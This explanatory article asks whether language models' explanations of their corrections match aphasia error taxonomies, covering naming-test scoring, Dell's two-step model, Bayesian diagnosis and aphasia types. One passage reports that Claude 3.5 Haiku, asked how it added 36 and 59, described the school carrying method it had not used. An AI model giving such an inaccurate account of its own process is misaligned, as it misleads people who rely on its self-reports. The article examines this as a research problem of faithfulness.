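# Language models' explanations of their corrections: testing them against taxonomies of aphasic errors

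## Corrections, explanations and levels of language processing

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can correct a faulty sentence and explain the correction. The explanation may go beyond grammar to diagnose how the writer made the error, for example by picking the wrong word or losing track of the verb's subject. Neurologists and linguists have diagnosed errors in this way for more than a century, mostly from the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage. Their classifications of aphasic errors could be used to check a model's explanations. Portillo López (2025) proposed this comparison in *Imperfect Language, Artificial Intelligence, and the Human Mind*, but no published study appears to have carried it out in full.

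### Three explanations of one correction

Portillo López illustrates errors of meaning with "The dog meows", written by someone thinking of a cat. A model would probably change it to "The cat meows" and could justify the change in three ways.

- A rule explanation states which norm of the language the error breaks: "The noun 'dog' does not fit an animal that meows."
- A source explanation states which stage of the writer's processing went wrong: "The writer meant 'cat' and picked a closely related word instead."
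- A self-explanation states how the model arrived at its own output: "I compared the noun with the verb, found a clash and replaced the noun."

A dictionary is enough to check the rule explanation but not the source explanation, because the writer could have produced the same three words for several reasons. She may have known the word "cat" and slipped. She may have mistaken the animal for a dog in poor light, so that the error arose before she looked for a word. Or she may be learning English and have confused the two nouns. Evidence would have to come from her: what she meant, whether she corrected herself, and what other errors she makes. Even the correction depends on a guess about what she meant, since "The dog barks" would fix the sentence equally well. The self-explanation is a claim about the model's computation, and checking it requires experiments on the model.

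With the Spanish verb "haber", a true rule explanation can lead to a false source explanation. In the standard language, "haber" stays singular when it means "there is" or "there are", so "Había muchas personas" ("There were many people") is correct and "Habían muchas personas" is not. A model that cites this norm is right, but it is probably wrong if it adds that the writer's grammatical processing broke down. *Pluralización de haber existencial en el Corpus del español del siglo XXI* (Criado de Diego, 2018) reports the plural in 606 of 20,563 verb forms that came with a plural noun phrase, or 2.9%. In a smaller sample, the share in speech was 9.4%. The share also varied considerably by region, at 0.3% in written texts from Spain and 6.6% in those from the Andes. Educated people use the plural too, even in formal writing. This pattern looks much more like a competing grammar, in which the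 noun counts as the subject, than like separate slips.

A model's explanation of its own behavior can sound sensible and still be wrong. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model used parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, however, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, which is correct arithmetic but not what it had done. Anthropic suggests that models learn to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but have to find their own way of doing them. Training text is also full of grammar lessons, so a model's explanation of how it corrected a sentence could likewise differ from how it did so.

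A model's self-explanation could be true by chance. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore reserves "introspection" for self-reports that match the model's behaviour and arise from the process they describe. Faithfulness is the usual term for how closely a self-explanation matches what caused the output.

### From message to speech

A source explanation presupposes that speaking has stages that can fail separately. Bastiaanse and Ohlerth (2023), in *Presurgical Language Mapping*, describe these stages for naming a picture of a cat. The speaker recognises the animal and calls up the concept, which does not yet involve language. She then picks a word by its meaning. Words with similar meanings, such as "dog", become active at the same time, and she has to suppress them. Next she retrieves the sound form of the word, puts its speech sounds in order, and plans and makes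 the movements needed to say it. Each step takes roughly a tenth of a second.

This account leaves out grammar because naming a picture doesn't require a sentence. *Incremental Phonological Encoding during Unscripted Sentence Production* adds a grammatical level, at which speakers decide which noun is the subject and which is the object, and put words and phrases in order. That makes five processing levels. The table applies them to a speaker whose target (the sentence she meant to produce) is "The cat meows".

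| Processing level | What the speaker does | What a failure could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Settles what to express | Takes the cat for a dog and says "The dog meows" |
| Word choice | Picks words that fit the message | Knows it is a cat but says "The dog meows" |
| Grammar | Assigns roles, orders words, adds endings | "Cat meow" |
| Sounds | Puts the speech sounds of each word in order | "The dat meows" |
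| Articulation | Moves the tongue, lips and jaw | Slurs a sentence that she had planned correctly |

A failure of the message and a failure of word choice can produce the same sentence, so neither a person nor a model can reliably identify the level from the words alone. Researchers also disagree about how separate the levels are. Portillo López notes that in the influential model that the psycholinguist Willem Levelt published in 1989, the levels run strictly in order, while in rival models several can be active at once and compete. If the rival models are right, some errors have no single level of origin, and asking which level produced them has no correct answer.

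Much of the evidence for the levels comes from aphasia. Stroke is a common cause. *Machine learning models in post-stroke aphasia*, a review, reports that about 30% of stroke patients develop aphasia and that 30 to 43% of those still have language problems after six months. Aphasia can affect speaking, understanding, reading and writing, but seldom all to the same degree. People with Broca's aphasia tend to drop function words and endings, for example, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but substitute or invent words. A paraphasia is an unintended word or string of sounds produced in place of the target. Bastiaanse and Ohlerth give the example of a patient who names a picture of a table as "chair". They trace the error to word choice, where the speaker has failed to suppress a word with a related meaning.

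A taxonomy of aphasic errors lists types of error, often with the level of language processing that researchers think is responsible for each. Researchers infer these levels from many patients and from a theory of speaking, so an answer key based on them is less reliable than a dictionary.

### What a language model does with a faulty sentence

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, whereas people assemble speech from single sounds and syllables. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) gives this difference as the likely reason that models with deliberately disturbed layers make few sound errors, which are common in aphasia. So when a text model attributes the error in "The dat meows" to the level of sounds, it is describing a level that it probably lacks, though it may still be right about the speaker.

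Inside the model each token becomes a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Every layer updates the numbers in the light of the surrounding tokens. Nobody assigns a layer to grammar or to word choice; whatever division of labour exists develops in training. After the last layer the model gives a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole string:

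P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

It is tempting to treat a low value as the sign of an error. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why this fails. Models give every string some probability above zero, including ungrammatical ones, and the probability depends on more than grammar. The paper writes it as

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

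Here s is the string and m is a message the speaker might have wanted to express. The variable g is 1 if the speaker followed the grammar in expressing it and 0 if they made an error. The sum runs over all messages and both values of g. An unusual message therefore lowers the probability of even a grammatical sentence. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons.

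The remedy is to compare minimal pairs, two strings that convey nearly the same message but differ by one error, such as "A moon emerges" and "A moon emerge". Hu and colleagues studied 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese and found that differences in probability within pairs correlated with differences in human acceptability judgements. Probability was poor at separating grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones when the sentences were unpaired.

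The same equation is a useful model of correction. Errors are rare, and each additional error makes a string much less likely, so the best guess at the message behind "A moon emerge" is the message of the nearest grammatical sentence. "The dog meows" is harder because it is already grammatical. The writer may have meant to report a meowing dog and made no error, or meant to report a cat and made one error. The first message is improbable, while the second is ordinary but requires an improbable slip. Changing "dog" to "cat" assumes that the second explanation is more likely.

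But g has only two values, error and no error, and nothing in the equation distinguishes a wrong word choice from a slip of the finger. A model could in principle estimate all these probabilities well and correct nearly every sentence, yet have no basis for a source explanation.

A poor explanation also doesn't prove poor grammar. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training data never included the word "grammatical". Its knowledge of sentence structure would equal any other model's, but it would still fail the question "Is this sentence grammatical?" A bigger worry for explanations is the converse, that a model can learn the vocabulary of linguistics from textbooks and use it fluently without drawing on whatever produced the correction.

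### The Portillo López study and its proposal

Portillo López collected more than 550 errors from posts on Reddit, X and Telegram by adult native speakers of Spanish. He gave them to six models in batches of 50, using a single prompt with no worked examples. He instructed the models to identify any error of spelling, grammar, syntax or style, correct it and explain why it was wrong, or to confirm that everything was correct. All six models caught every error with "haber" and every case of dequeísmo, the incorrect insertion of "de", as in "creo de que" for "creo que" ("I think that"). The table shows the percentage of errors that each model detected in the other four categories.

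| Error type | GPT-5 | GPT-4 | Grok | Llama-3 | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 66.7 | 61.4 | 65.3 | 54.7 | 53.5 | 63.6 |
| Syntactic | 92.7 | 89.1 | 76.5 | 87.6 | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| Lexical | 88.5 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 78.8 | 75.6 | 89.2 |
| Semantic | 76.8 | 75.3 | 81.2 | 86.9 | 82.7 | 79.7 |

The perfect scores are for two errors that usage guides warn against by name. Spelling has the lowest score, which is less surprising given what counted as a miss. No model flagged a sentence in one post that began with a lowercase letter after a question mark. The models also didn't flag "Aquí abundan las faltas de ortografía y faltas de respeto" ("Spelling mistakes and disrespect abound here"), where Portillo López requires a second "las". That ruling is strict, and some of the misses may be disagreements about the norm.

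The differences between models deserve little weight. On the 90 spelling errors, GPT-5's lead over Gemini is 12 sentences. The study reports no results for error-free sentences, so a model that marked every sentence as wrong would have scored 100%. The models are also old. OpenAI has replaced both of its entries, most recently with the family presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* in November 2026, so the rates describe the models of late 2025.

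Portillo López scored only detection, which is the larger gap for the question of explanations. His prompt asked for a reason with every correction, and the six models probably wrote more than two thousand explanations, but he does not report whether they were right.

He suggests a follow-up study that would check models' explanations against the categories neurolinguists use for disorders such as Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. Its aim would be to find out whether the models "reason" (the quotation marks are his) about which processing level has failed. His paper includes a rough basis for this comparison in a table that pairs four types of aphasia with the levels they affect.

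His corpus is unsuitable for this purpose, though. It contains no speech, as he acknowledges, and so no slips of the tongue, which are the main evidence for the sounds level. The writers were also ordinary social media users. Many of them will have misspelled a word because they never learned the rule, and aphasia taxonomies have no category for that. He also uses "formal error" for a non-existent word such as "hayn", whereas in aphasia research it means a real word that resembles the target only in sound, such as "mat" for "cat".

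Suppose someone solves these problems and has a model name a level for each of several hundred aphasic errors. The result is two columns of labels, the model's and the taxonomy's. Simple percentage agreement would flatter the model if one level dominates both columns, because the labels would often coincide by luck. The standard remedy is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

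Suppose the model's explanations attribute 50% of the errors to word choice, 30% to grammar and 20% to sounds, while the corresponding shares under the taxonomy are 40%, 30% and 30%. The two would agree by chance on 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.35 of the errors. If they actually agree on 0.70, kappa is (0.70 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.54. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

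The nearest existing work, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026), compares the errors that a 40-layer model and patients make in naming pictures, but does not examine explanations. A high kappa on explanations would be a new result, showing that a model's source explanations agree with those of specialists. It would not settle whether models do this "in a way that mimics human understanding", which Portillo López also wants to know. A model might match the specialists because it inferred from each error what had gone wrong, or because it was trained on their textbooks. In either case, its diagnosis might have played no part in the correction it was supposed to explain.

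## How a wrong word is traced to a stage of word production

Errors are easiest to trace to their source in picture naming, because the examiner knows which word the patient was trying to say. If a patient sees a drawing of a cat and says "mat", the target was "cat". In ordinary conversation, raters first have to work out the intended word, and they may disagree. Much of the research therefore uses the 175 drawings of common objects presented in *The Philadelphia Naming Test* (Roach, Schwartz and colleagues, 1996).

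Scorers classify each response by its relation to the target word. This step is nearly mechanical, but inferring the stage of word production from the class of error is much less certain.

### Classifying the error

Scorers judge the patient's first complete attempt at the name and skip any fragments before it. They ask whether the attempt is a real word, whether it sounds like the target and whether it is related to the target in meaning. The table gives the results for five responses to the target "cat".

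| Response | Real word? | Sounds like "cat"? | Related in meaning? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | Yes | No | Yes | Semantic error |
| "mat" | Yes | Yes | No | Formal error |
| "rat" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mixed error |
| "log" | Yes | No | No | Unrelated error |
| "dat" | No | Yes | Does not apply | Nonword error |

A non-existent word that sounds nothing like the target, such as "flurp", is a neologism. Researchers merge neologisms with nonword errors when fitting the computer model described below.

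The Moss Rehabilitation Research Institute's *Detailed Guide to Philadelphia Naming Test (PNT) Scoring* uses a looser criterion for sounding alike than most people would expect. Two shared sounds are enough wherever they occur, so "monster" is a formal error for "snail". One shared sound is enough if it starts both words, ends both words, is the stressed vowel in both or has the same position in the same syllable. "Jacket" counts as sounding like "vest" because both end in a t, which makes it a mixed error, although the shared t may be a coincidence. Anyone who argues that patients make unusually many mixed errors has to allow for such coincidences.

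The criterion for meaning is also broad, covering synonyms, members of the same category, broader and narrower terms, and associated things, such as "park" for "bench". Visual resemblance alone does not count, so "tie" for a picture of a waterfall is an unrelated error. The category also does not show whether a patient who says "dog" mistook the animal or picked the wrong word.

If the patient has a motor speech disorder, which disrupts the planning or control of speech movements, the rules allow the scorer to forgive one wrong sound per response, so "dat" would count as correct. Other responses involve two failures in a row. In an example from a Moss Rehabilitation Research Institute flowchart, a patient who should say "horse" selects "sheep" but says "sheet". A scorer using only the three questions would classify "sheet" as an unrelated error and miss both failures.

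The instructions are not fully consistent. In the Moss Rehabilitation Research Institute's *Philadelphia Naming Test Scoring Protocol* (1996), scorers first check whether the response sounds like the target, and they code any real word that does as a formal error. They consider the mixed category only if the response does not sound like the target. Taken literally, this would make "rat" a formal error and leave the mixed category empty, but the detailed guide defines a mixed error as one that meets the criteria for both sound and meaning. Trained scorers still agree well in practice. Martin and Dell (2019), in *Maintenance Versus Transmission Deficits*, report a kappa of 0.77 between two scorers who applied the test's rules to a similar set of pictures.

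Decisions this regular are good candidates for automation. In *ParAlg*, Casilio, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2023) tested a program that sorts naming errors into six types, using 11,999 archived responses to the Philadelphia Naming Test. They measured its agreement with human scorers by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the program applies a label wrongly or misses a case. The average was 0.78 when the program received every response as a string of speech sounds, and 0.87 when it received real words in ordinary spelling. The second score was higher partly because the transcribers had already decided which responses were real words.

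Some of the disagreements came from human mistakes, mostly in judging similarity of sound, where the rule is explicit but tedious to apply. ParAlg's mistakes mostly concerned similarity of meaning, for which there is no comparable rule. ParAlg assigns each error to a category, but explaining the error's source requires a theory of how speakers find words.

### The two-step model

The best-known theory of this kind is the interactive two-step model. The psychologist Gary Dell published an early version in 1986, and *Lexical Access in Aphasic and Nonaphasic Speakers* (Dell, Schwartz and colleagues, 1997) applied the theory to aphasia. The model is a network with three layers of units, which represent semantic features (for a cat, perhaps "furry" and "pet"), words, and phonemes (individual speech sounds). Activation flows in both directions between features and words, and between words and phonemes.

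Dell, Lawler and colleagues (2004), in *Models of errors of omission in aphasic naming*, set out the procedure in detail. Naming starts with a jolt of 10 units of activation to each semantic feature of the target. Activation then spreads for eight time steps. At each step, the activation A of a unit j is

A(j, t) = A(j, t − 1) × (1 − d) + Σ w(i, j) × A(i, t − 1) + noise

Here t is the time step and d is the decay rate, the share of its activation that a unit loses at each step. The sum runs over all units i that connect to j, and w(i, j) is the weight, or strength, of the connection. The noise grows with the unit's activation.

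With the settings for a healthy speaker, every weight is 0.04 and the decay rate is 0.6. Without noise, a feature with 10 units therefore passes 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 units to each connected word in the first time step and decays to 4 units. "Cat" receives 0.4 units from each of its features, and "dog" only from those the two animals share.

After eight steps the model selects the most active noun, which completes the choice of a word. It then gives that word a jolt of 100 units and lets activation spread for another eight steps. Finally, it selects the most active first consonant, vowel and last consonant. The implemented model produces only three-sound words of this form.

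Errors occur because other units become active along with the right ones. "Dog" gains activation through the features it shares with "cat". As "cat" becomes active, so do its phonemes, which pass activation back to every word that contains them, including "mat". "Rat" gains activation in both ways. Noise occasionally makes one of these competitors more active than "cat", or in extreme cases the unrelated word "log". In the model, no connection suppresses a competitor, so "cat" wins only by being more active, whereas Bastiaanse and Ohlerth describe speakers as actively suppressing related words. Martin and Dell report that the healthy settings yield 97% correct answers, 2% semantic errors and 1% mixed errors.

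In the strictly ordered model of Levelt and his colleagues, as Mascelloni and colleagues describe it, only the sounds of the word the speaker selected become active. In *Models of word production*, Levelt also adds two later steps, phonetic encoding and articulation, which Dell's model leaves out.

The two theories imply different sources for the same error, saying "mat" for "cat". In a strictly serial model, the sounds of "cat" are still inactive while the speaker is choosing a word, so "mat" is no more likely to be chosen than "log". Nearly every "mat" would be an error in assembling sounds. In Dell's model, feedback from phonemes makes "mat" more likely to be chosen, so some instances of "mat" are errors in choosing the word.

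Mixed errors, such as saying "rat" for "cat", are the usual evidence for feedback. If sound plays no part in word choice, "rat" should be no more common than its related meaning and a chance similarity in sound would predict, but Dell and other proponents of feedback cite studies in which mixed errors exceed that level. A defender of the serial model could reply that speakers check their planned words before saying them, and that they are more likely to miss "rat" than "dog" because "rat" is closer to "cat".

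### Damage and the fit to patients

Dell, Schwartz and colleagues at first simulated aphasia by weakening all the connections together or by speeding up decay. Foygel and Dell (2000), in *Models of impaired lexical access in speech production*, replaced these settings with a semantic weight, s, for the strength of the connections between features and words, and a phonological weight, p, for the strength of those between words and phonemes. Their version fitted the existing patient data as well as the old one did. It also better explained patients who make almost only semantic errors or almost only sound errors, which damage to the whole network does not easily produce.

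Lowering s makes the target word stand out less from the noise. If s drops from 0.04 to 0.005, each feature passes on 0.05 units in the first time step instead of 0.4, and a wrong word is more likely to be selected. Lowering p makes the target's phonemes stand out less. Martin and Dell's rule of thumb is that many nonword and formal errors with few semantic errors suggest a low p, while many wrong words and no nonword errors suggest a low s.

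Dell, Schwartz and colleagues also proposed the continuity thesis, according to which every patient's errors should fall somewhere between a healthy speaker's pattern and a random one. Responses approach the random pattern as the weights approach zero. In that pattern, the speaker produces English-sounding strings with no regard for the target, and how often such a string happens to be a word, or a word similar to the target, depends only on the vocabulary of English. With only s and p to adjust, the model can't reproduce most of the possible mixtures of the six response types, so a good fit is not automatic.

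*Voxel-based lesion-parameter mapping*, by Dell, Schwartz and colleagues, shows the fitting for one patient. The best match was s = 0.005 and p = 0.018. Both are well below the healthy value of 0.04, so this patient seems to have damage at both steps.

| Response | Patient | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 21% |
| Semantic error | 7% | 12% |
| Formal error | 15% | 19% |
| Mixed error | 2% | 3% |
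| Unrelated error | 29% | 20% |
| Nonword error | 26% | 26% |

The model produces too few unrelated words and too many semantic errors, but the overall pattern is close. The researchers then gave the model a harder test, word repetition, which they had not used to set s and p. People repeating a word they have just heard can partly bypass word choice and go straight from the heard sounds to the spoken ones. The researchers estimated the strength of this route from the patient's repetition of nonwords and predicted that the patient would repeat 98% of real words correctly. The actual figure was 97%.

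Schwartz and colleagues reported in 2006 that the model also explained 94.5% of the variance in the naming patterns of 94 patients, whom they had not selected for their type of aphasia. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because patients differ enormously in how many pictures they name correctly, and any model with a setting for severity will capture much of that difference. The model can't reproduce the patterns of a few patients well. It also produced too few mixed errors until its builders changed its vocabulary to double the chance of one, from 0.004 to 0.008.

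Ruml and Caramazza (2000), in *An evaluation of a computational model of lexical access*, argued that the 1997 version fit the data poorly and that its builders' conclusions would not follow even if it fit well. Dell, Schwartz and colleagues (2000), in *The Role of Computational Models in Neuropsychological Investigations of Language*, replied that this analysis was out of line with how psychologists use models. The critics' broader point has held up better than that reply suggests, because rival models can also fit the data. According to the Psychonomic Society's *SLAM dunk for aphasia*, a later model matched the errors of 255 patients better than Foygel and Dell's did. The later model divides the phonological level into auditory and motor parts, so even the number of levels is open to dispute.

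Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, raise the related objection that the argument is circular. Researchers used error patterns to define the two steps, built a model with those steps, and then took the model's fit to error patterns as evidence for the steps. Yang and colleagues look for independent evidence in a damaged vision-language model that names the same 175 pictures.

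Brain scans offer another way to avoid this circularity, since they aren't used to score the errors. The lesion-mapping study estimated s and p for 103 stroke patients and looked for brain areas where damage was associated with a low value of each. The two weights mapped largely onto different areas, and Martin and Dell add that they were independent of each other across these patients. This is good evidence that s and p measure different things. Surprisingly, low p was associated with damage to areas involved in hearing, feeling and moving, and not with damage to Wernicke's area, where the standard account places the stored sound forms of words.

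Even with the scans, s doesn't measure word choice alone. The researchers intend it to reflect the step from meaning to word, but they acknowledge that damage to the concepts themselves also causes semantic errors and so lowers the estimate of s. A source explanation that attributes "dog" to word choice could therefore be wrong even if the patient's s is very low.

### Why "mat" has two possible sources

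A speaker who says "dog" for "cat" has almost certainly chosen the wrong word (or the wrong concept), because an error in assembling the sounds would have to change all three and happen to produce the name of another pet. "Dat" is an error in assembling the sounds, because a speaker can't choose a word that doesn't exist. "Mat" could be either, because the speaker may have chosen "mat", or may have chosen "cat" and got the first sound wrong.

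Some studies assign errors to a stage by definition. *Types of naming errors in chronic post-stroke aphasia*, a 2018 imaging study, links semantic and phonological errors to the loss of nerve fibres in different pathways. Its scorers counted every formal error as phonological. This convention is workable for studying brain damage, but using it to grade a language model's explanations would mean marking "the speaker picked a similar-sounding word" wrong every time.

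Walker, Hickok and Fridriksson (2017), in *A Cognitive Psychometric Model for Assessment of Picture Naming Abilities in Aphasia*, estimate which step of naming an error came from. They analysed 63,875 responses from 365 people with aphasia, each of whom had attempted all 175 pictures. Their model describes naming as a tree of steps, each with its own probability of success. For most steps, this probability depends on both the person's ability and the difficulty of the picture. A formal error can come from two branches of the tree, and the model estimates the probability of each from the person's other responses and the target word.

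The chance that a slip of one sound produces another real word depends on the word the patient is trying to say. It averages about 0.23 across the test's pictures, close to the 0.26 that Dell, Schwartz and colleagues had assumed for all of them, but Walker and colleagues' estimates for single pictures run from 0.01 to 0.80. Many words differ from "pie" by one sound, such as "tie" and "buy", while practically none differ from "octopus" by only one. A slip of one sound is therefore a good explanation when a patient shown a pie says "tie", but a patient who is shown an octopus and says "otter", which the scoring guide counts as similar in sound, probably chose the wrong word.

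Even with this much data, the two sources remain hard to separate. The model's least certain estimates were for the ability to avoid wrong words that sound like the target, because a failure to assemble sounds can produce the same errors. Still, the estimates seem to measure something real. The ability to pick the right word from close competitors best predicted scores on tests of word meaning, and the ability to assemble sounds best predicted how well people repeated single words and nonwords. Neither set of scores was used to fit the model, so these results are a better argument for the two levels than another close match to naming errors would be.

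Even after the level of an error is found, its mechanism is still unknown. A speaker may fail to produce the k of "cat" because the connection to it is weak or because its activation fades too fast. To distinguish these causes, Martin and Dell asked patients to name pictures after a wait of one second or five. Of the 27 patients whose results they analysed, three did significantly better after the longer wait (one rose from 57% correct to 73%) and three did significantly worse (one fell from 77% to 53%). In simulations, weak connections reproduced the improvement, because activation had more time to build up, and fast decay reproduced the decline. Most patients showed no clear change, which the model can explain as a combination of both problems.

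Missing answers can also be misleading, because speakers seem to check what they are about to say, and some may hold back a response they recognise as a nonword. Dell, Lawler and colleagues mention a patient, AK, who named few pictures correctly but produced surprisingly few nonword errors and often gave no answer. Counting only spoken errors would make AK's sound assembly seem less impaired than it probably was.

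### Combining the evidence from several errors

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine such clues. The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose that a speaker has either semantic-lexical damage (a low s) or phonological damage (a low p), and that both are equally likely before he says anything. With semantic-lexical damage, the probability that he makes a formal error on a given picture is 0.04. With phonological damage it is 0.10. He sees a cat and says "mat". The probability that his damage is phonological is now

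P(phonological | formal error) = (0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.5) ≈ 0.71

This favours phonological damage, but a diagnosis on this basis would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. Now suppose that he makes a nonword error on the next picture. Let the probability of such an error be 0.05 with semantic-lexical damage and 0.30 with phonological damage. The result of the first calculation becomes the starting point of the second:

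P(phonological | both errors) = (0.30 × 0.71) / (0.30 × 0.71 + 0.05 × 0.29) ≈ 0.94

If his second error had been semantic, with a probability of 0.15 under semantic-lexical damage and 0.03 under phonological damage, the probability of phonological damage would have dropped to 0.33, reversing the conclusion. The result also depends on the target word. If the first picture had been an octopus, the probability of a formal error under phonological damage might have been 0.01 instead of 0.10, and that error alone would have put the probability of phonological damage at only 0.20.

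Many patients, like the one in the table above, have both kinds of damage, so the choice between two hypotheses is too simple. The calculation also assumes that, given the type of damage, one error does not affect the next. But patients sometimes repeat an earlier answer, often enough that the test has a separate code for it, and a repeated "mat" is weaker evidence than a new error would be.

Diagnosing the speaker is also different from diagnosing the error. The probability that this speaker has phonological damage is 0.94, but he could still have chosen the wrong word when he said "mat", as healthy speakers sometimes do. A source explanation is about that one occasion, so it requires a further inference from what usually goes wrong for this speaker to what probably went wrong here.

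A good source explanation of "mat" would therefore give a degree of confidence and draw on the speaker's other errors: "He probably chose 'cat' and got the first sound wrong, since he also produces many nonwords and few semantic errors." A language model that sees only the one response lacks the evidence of his other errors, so if it attributes the error to the sounds level with complete confidence, it overstates the evidence, even if it is right.

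## Aphasia types and symptom lists as a standard of comparison

Clinicians usually diagnose aphasia from how a person speaks, understands and repeats, and seldom from a single error. They often summarise the results as a type, such as Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. Portillo López proposed comparing models' explanations with these types. The types are poorly suited to this because patients of the same type can have quite different problems and nobody can identify a type from one sentence. Lists of separate symptoms are better suited, but experts who apply them to written transcripts often disagree.

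### The four common types

Wilson (2025), in *Acquired Language Disorders*, traces the types of aphasia to two physicians. In 1861 Paul Broca described a patient who had lost the ability to speak and whose autopsy showed damage to the left frontal lobe. In 1874 Carl Wernicke linked damage to the left temporal lobe with poor comprehension and fluent but garbled speech. He predicted further types from damage to other centres and the pathways between them, and clinicians still classify aphasia on this basis.

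| Type | Fluency | Comprehension | Repetition | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broca's | Short, effortful phrases | Fairly good, weaker for sentences | Poor | Missing function words and endings |
| Wernicke's | Fluent | Poor | Poor | Wrong and invented words |
| Conduction | Fluent | Fairly good | Poor | Sound errors, often with several attempts at a word |
| Anomic | Fluent | Good | Good | Missing or vague words |

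*Aphasia*, a guide from the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders, illustrates Broca's aphasia with "book book two table", for "There are two books on the table". Its example of Wernicke's aphasia begins "You know that smoodle pinkered, and that I want to get him round". A language model could probably correct the first example but could only guess at what the second speaker meant. The speaker might not be much help, since people with Wernicke's aphasia often don't notice their mistakes.

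### Assigning a type with the Western Aphasia Battery

Clinicians in the United States most often use the Western Aphasia Battery (WAB), which scores spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. These scores are combined into an Aphasia Quotient from 0 to 100, which measures severity. A quotient above 93.7 counts as normal.

The examiner assigns the type using a separate set of rules. *Topological inference on brain networks across subtypes of post-stroke aphasia* explains that the examiner splits patients into two groups on each of three scores: fluency, comprehension and repetition. A fluency score of 5 or more out of 10 counts as fluent, and 4 or less counts as non-fluent. The three splits give eight types, which are the four in the table, global aphasia, and three rarer "transcortical" types in which repetition is relatively good.

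Small differences in score can change the diagnosis. *Audiovisual integration of speech in a patient with Broca's Aphasia* reports the scores of two Danish patients, ML and MK. Their totals for spontaneous speech were almost the same, at 13 and 14 out of 20. But ML scored 4 for fluency and MK scored 6, so ML had Broca's aphasia and MK had Wernicke's. One more point for fluency would have ruled out Broca's aphasia for ML. ML did worse than MK at following sequences of spoken commands (28 against 35 out of 80), although poor comprehension is supposed to be characteristic of Wernicke's aphasia.

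The fluency score is also partly subjective. Examiners base it mostly on how much the patient says and how grammatical it is, but they also consider hesitations, word-finding difficulty and wrong words, so a score of 4 could reflect trouble at several processing levels.

*A quick aphasia battery for efficient, reliable, and multidimensional assessment of language* (Wilson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient, A4, whose speech was halting and lacked grammatical words. He also had apraxia of speech, a disorder of planning speech movements. The clinicians had little doubt that he had Broca's aphasia, but two raters gave him a fluency score of 5, which made it conduction aphasia under the rules of the Western Aphasia Battery (WAB). If a model's explanations were graded against the aphasia type, a fluency score one point lower would change the correct explanation of A4's errors,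 even though he had said exactly the same things.

### Does each type have its own processing level?

The simplest standard of comparison would equate Broca's aphasia with a failure of grammar and Wernicke's with a failure of word meaning. This is partly true. "Book book two table" lacks a verb, a preposition and a plural ending, but its content words are correct.

But people with Broca's aphasia often also have trouble with articulation. Among the 16 long-term patients Wilson and colleagues tested, scores for building sentences and for planning speech movements correlated at 0.95, so the two problems nearly always came together. A patient may leave out small words because each word takes great effort to say. In that case, "his grammar failed" would be the wrong source explanation for a typical Broca's error.

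The Wernicke's example fits the mapping even less well. "Smoodle" and "pinkered" are not real words, and in the two-step model of naming, such errors arise when the speaker assembles a word's sounds. "Pinkered" also has a regular past-tense ending, so some of the grammar seems intact, but the sentence ends with the ungrammatical "like you want before". A key that assigned the whole sentence to word meaning would misclassify most of its errors.

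Patients within a type also vary. Patient A11 in Wilson and colleagues' study met the WAB criteria for conduction aphasia, but unlike the five other conduction patients, she left out much of the grammar when she spoke. She also understood sentences very well, and none of the traditional types fitted her. Another patient, A5, counted as a case of Broca's aphasia but could not speak at all, so he produced no grammatical errors to explain.

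In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) adopt the premise from earlier research that aphasia types are not natural kinds. A natural kind is a grouping that exists whether or not anyone has named it, such as a chemical element. All gold atoms have 79 protons, which explains their other properties. People with Broca's aphasia share no such property and are grouped together only because their scores fall on the same side of three cut-offs. Wilson and colleagues argue that most cases result from different degrees of damage to several interacting language systems, and that a profile of scores describes a patient better than a type does.

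*Four dimensions of naturalistic language production in aphasia after stroke* (Casilio, Kasdan and colleagues, 2024) used brain scans to compare the symptoms of 118 people with the location of their brain damage in the first days after a stroke. Wrong words, wrong sounds and word-finding trouble went mainly with damage towards the back of the left hemisphere, while missing grammar and motor speech problems went mainly with damage towards the front. This roughly matches the division that Broca and Wernicke found, but the areas overlapped, so the site of the damage would not reliably identify the level of an error. The study also left out 66 patients who said too little or spoke too unintelligibly to rate, so its results may not hold for the most severe cases.

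The mapping also depends on the language. English speakers with agrammatism can drop an ending and still produce a word, as in "she walk". In Spanish the bare stem "habl-" is not a word, so a speaker who can't find the ending of "habla" ("speaks") has to use another form, perhaps the infinitive "hablar". The same failure looks like an omission in English and a substitution in Spanish. An answer key that defines agrammatism by omissions would not cover many Spanish cases, which is a problem for a proposal that began with Spanish errors.

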